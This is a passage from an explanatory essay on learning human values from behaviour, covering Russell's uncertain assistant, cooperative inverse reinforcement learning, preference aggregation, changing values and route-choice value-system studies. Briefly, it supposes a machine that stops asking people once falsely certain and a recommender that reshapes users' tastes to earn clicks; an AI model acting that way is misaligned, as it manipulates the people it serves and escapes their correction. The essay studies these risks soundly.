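Widening the domain a little at a time may not be enough to reach human values, because at some point the task changes. The driver in the worked example has preferences about hills and travel time, so a reward function fitted to her trips can be used to evaluate a road she has never seen by comparing it with roads she knows. But if someone offered her a drug that would stop her grieving for her brother, she might never have formed any criteria for judging the offer, in which case her past choices wouldn't contain them. The fitted reward function might still give the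 offer a number, but that number would come from the analyst's choice of features and tie-breakers.

Even unlimited data might not help researchers infer a person's values from her behaviour. Suppose they could put her in any simulated situation, with false memories to match, and record what she does. If the false memories changed her values, the experiment would measure the changed values instead of the ones she had before.

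### An assistant that isn't sure

The main argument for trying anyway comes from Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022). Developers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell argues that in the real world they have very little chance of specifying the objective completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine would do more damage with a wrong one.

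He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the objective. Such a machine would try to satisfy people's preferences, which it would learn from their behaviour, including any choice they make. People have left an enormous record of their choices in what they bought, built, wrote and complained about.

Uncertainty about a person's wishes would make a machine more deferential. Suppose a machine is considering throwing out a woman's old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would welcome this, a result worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, a result worth −10. Throwing them out is worth 2 on average. Asking her first is worth 6, because the machine then goes ahead only if she would welcome it. If it were already certain of her wishes, it would gain nothing by asking.

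The benefit depends on how the assistant interprets her answers. If it assigns probability q to her answering correctly, asking is worth 10q − 4, so it will ask only if q is above 60%. It can become certain of something false, as the analyst did in the café example, and would then stop asking. Uncertainty therefore protects people only while the machine still assigns a reasonable probability to the truth.

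### Teaching as well as acting

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with using ordinary IRL to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that watches a woman make coffee and adopts her reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal that she gets what she wants. The second is that ordinary IRL assumes the person doesn't respond to the machine that is learning from her.

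The second problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. A teacher might do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, or demonstrate what to do when the pot has been on the heating plate too long. But an ordinary IRL algorithm that saw her leave the pot there for the demonstration could conclude that she likes burnt coffee.

Cooperative IRL models a person and a robot as players in a game. They receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Because they share the reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, so the designers don't have to add a separate reward for either.

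Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth p to the person and each staple 1 − p. The robot initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose p is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If the robot assumes that she makes what she likes best and she makes two staples, it can infer only that p is below 0.5. The values in that range average 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each, the robot infers that p is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

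| She makes | Reward from her items | The robot makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same reasoning applies whenever p is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, the choice that earns her the most on her own turn also teaches the robot best. Averaged over all values of p, teaching adds only about 0.4% to the total, but one such case proves that expert demonstrations aren't always the best ones to learn from.

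The researchers found a larger difference in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point, using a reward it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. To find a more instructive path, the researchers maximised

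(reward along the path) − η × (mismatch in features)²

where the mismatch is between the path's features and those the robot would expect if it knew the true reward, and η sets the importance of teaching. This path visited both of the good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations gave the robot more accurate rewards and led it to behave better.

The robot also learned best when it modelled the person as somewhat inconsistent. If it modelled the person's choices as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path, and if it modelled them as random, the path gave no information about the reward function.

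The researchers computed the simulated teacher's demonstrations using the robot's own learning method. This gave the teacher a big advantage over real people, who would have to guess how the robot interprets their demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing the best pair of policies assumes that researchers can program both players, which is impossible when one is a person.

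The computation is also hard. A planner for both players has to choose a rule specifying the person's action under each possible reward function. With three actions and ten possible reward functions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation exponentially by exploiting the person's full information. Its method also allows the person to be less than fully rational. Teaching still emerged in the larger problems that could then be solved, but again as the computed solution to a game, not as observed human behaviour.

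### Outcomes that nobody can demonstrate

Cooperative IRL makes demonstrations more informative, but there are some things nobody can demonstrate, such as how to run a society in which people live to 200.

People may still be able to judge such a society. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* compares Russell's 2019 book with an earlier design for an AI system. It notes that the book suggests showing people films of possible future lives and asking which they prefer. The earlier design used interactive visualisations, and it used models of people, rather than the people themselves, to score each future.

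This answers the objection, but only by replacing demonstrations with preference comparisons. A film of a whole life also has to leave out almost everything, so whoever picks the scenes can influence the judgement. Models of people could evaluate far more futures than real people could, but a model built from choices in familiar situations may be as unreliable in unfamiliar ones as an inferred reward function.

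### People who disagree

In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell lists several problems that arise when one robot serves many people. He starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If everyone has the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without making someone else worse off maximises a weighted sum of their rewards. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

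Inverse reinforcement learning can't determine how much weight to give each person's preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office. When each is alone, Ann opens the window on 95% of days and Ben keeps it shut on 73% of days. If we model their choices with softmax, the difference in reward between their preferred and less preferred options is about 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so adding their rewards favours an open window. But Ann may just choose more consistently than Ben, and softmax can't distinguish that from caring more.

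Limiting everyone's values to between 0 and 1, as the earlier design did, prevents what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, someone who gets so much more out of everything that maximising the sum would mean giving them all of it. But the limit doesn't show that Ann's 1 means as much as Ben's. Someone has to make a moral decision about how to compare them.

Different beliefs complicate the weights further. Russell cites his 2018 result with Critch and Desai that the weights should then shift towards the people whose predictions turn out to be correct, as in a bet. If Ann expects rain and Ben expects sun, both may prefer a plan that favours her if it rains and him if it doesn't, but the loser may not think it fair afterwards.

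A machine can avoid much of the difficulty of combining different people's preferences by starting with changes that everyone would welcome. It then needs only each person's ranking of the options, and doesn't have to compare how strong different people's preferences are. This is probably the best use of inferred preferences across a large group, and it could cover a lot of medicine and engineering. It doesn't help with dividing a fixed amount of land, where more for one person means less for another.

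### Values that change

Russell's slides also describe people's preferences as inconsistent and "plastic". A model like the one that represents mice as switching between intentions can describe how someone's wants change, but not which of them an assistant should serve. If a student wants to be a musician at 20 and wishes at 40 that she had trained as a nurse, inferring her reward function accurately at both ages doesn't settle what the assistant should have done when she was 20.

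A machine that tries to satisfy preferences may also have an incentive to change them. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks, for example, can do better by making people's tastes more predictable. People can also appear satisfied because they have come to want less. If a woman who can't go to university eventually stops wanting to, her later choices will suggest that nothing is missing from her life.

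One way to deal with this is for the machine to learn in two stages. It first learns how people want to live while they work out what they value, such as whom they want to talk to and what influences they want to avoid. It then helps them live that way and learns the values they form. This allows for people's values being unfinished and rules out many kinds of manipulation. But it assumes that people are right about how they should form their values, and they could be wrong about that too. Even when everyone means well, the order in which someone hears two convincing moral arguments may affect the values she ends up with.

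### Wanting something and endorsing it

People also do things they wouldn't defend. Someone may spend every evening scrolling through arguments online and still call it a waste of her life. Her behaviour is good evidence of what attracts her attention but much weaker evidence of what she would endorse on reflection.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, goes further and objects to making preference satisfaction the goal. He holds that ethics concerns what makes a life flourish and what people owe one another, and that maximising preference satisfaction misses important parts of this. If people can prefer things that are bad for them or unjust to others, even a perfect record of their preferences wouldn't settle an ethical question.

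Russell partly concedes the point in his slides, where he describes real people as "nasty" and proposes giving no weight to preferences such as sadism and envy. That seems right, but designers have to make that judgement themselves, because a sadist's behaviour doesn't show that his preference should count for less than a kind person's.

A defender of value learning can reply that people's behaviour also includes reflection. They apologise, regret things, write laws and argue about ethics, and a machine can learn from all of this. The woman who calls her evenings a waste gives evidence of her values by saying so. This is the best reply available, and a record that includes such behaviour is much richer than a log of clicks or car trips. But someone still has to decide when to trust people's words over their actions, as with the smoker who wishes she could quit. The reply also doesn't fully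 answer Tasioulas, since a whole society can endorse something unjust after long reflection.

In practice, a machine may not need to settle these questions. An assistant that makes modest changes and lets people reverse them can do a lot of good with a rough idea of what they want. This is closer to narrow value learning applied broadly than to ambitious value learning.

### Sustainability, comfort and speed

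A few researchers have tried to infer values explicitly, in a domain small enough to check the results. In *Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues (2025) proposed learning people's values from the routes they choose. The researchers took 100 pairs of starting points and destinations from real trips but generated the routes themselves.

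Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They separate learning what each value means in the domain, which they assume is the same for everyone, from learning a person's "value system", the weights she gives to those values.

In one of their examples, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to her. The weights depend on the units, so "twice as important" means little until someone has decided how to measure each value.

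The main test used a map of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai and three values chosen in advance. Sustainability meant using less fuel, efficiency taking less time, and comfort avoiding fast roads. The algorithm recovered these meanings almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons between pairs of routes, each with a rating of how much better one route was by a given value. However, the task was easy because the algorithm's only inputs were fuel, time and a measure of comfort.

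The researchers then simulated ten drivers with different weights and used maximum entropy IRL to infer the weights from the drivers' behaviour. The table shows four of the drivers. The last column shows how often the true and inferred weights ranked two random routes in the same order.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
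| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The inferred weights reproduced every driver's choice of route, apart from ties. But the method assigned a 15% weight to sustainability for the driver in the last row, who doesn't care about it at all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The simulated drivers also always took their best route, so the data included no slightly worse choices that could show how close a decision was.

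In a second test, simulated firefighters balanced professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against "proximity", which meant saving as many lives as possible. These firefighters chose by softmax, and the method recovered the weights they gave the two values to within about 0.002.

Both results are cleaner than real data would allow. The researchers gave the algorithm the simulated people's exact policies instead of a limited number of recorded trips. They also assumed that people consider factors other than the listed values only to break ties. A real driver may save fuel because she is short of money, and the method would attribute this to sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions.

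### What demonstrations are still for

In the 2026 paper, the researchers use comparisons to learn what each value means, because demonstrations leave some preferences unknown. If someone always chooses A over B and C, her choices don't show which of B and C she prefers. Comparisons take up experts' time, however, and the researchers expect demonstrations to be relatively easy to collect by watching people, so they use demonstrations to learn how much weight each person gives to each value.

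Wiliński and colleagues divided the task in a similar way for language models, choosing which properties of an answer to measure and inferring from demonstrations how to combine them. Demonstrations are useful here because people often find it easier to show a trade-off than to state it as a number. But researchers still have to decide which values to include. If a driver takes a longer route to pass her mother's house, a method that includes only sustainability, comfort and efficiency can only attribute the detour to one of those.
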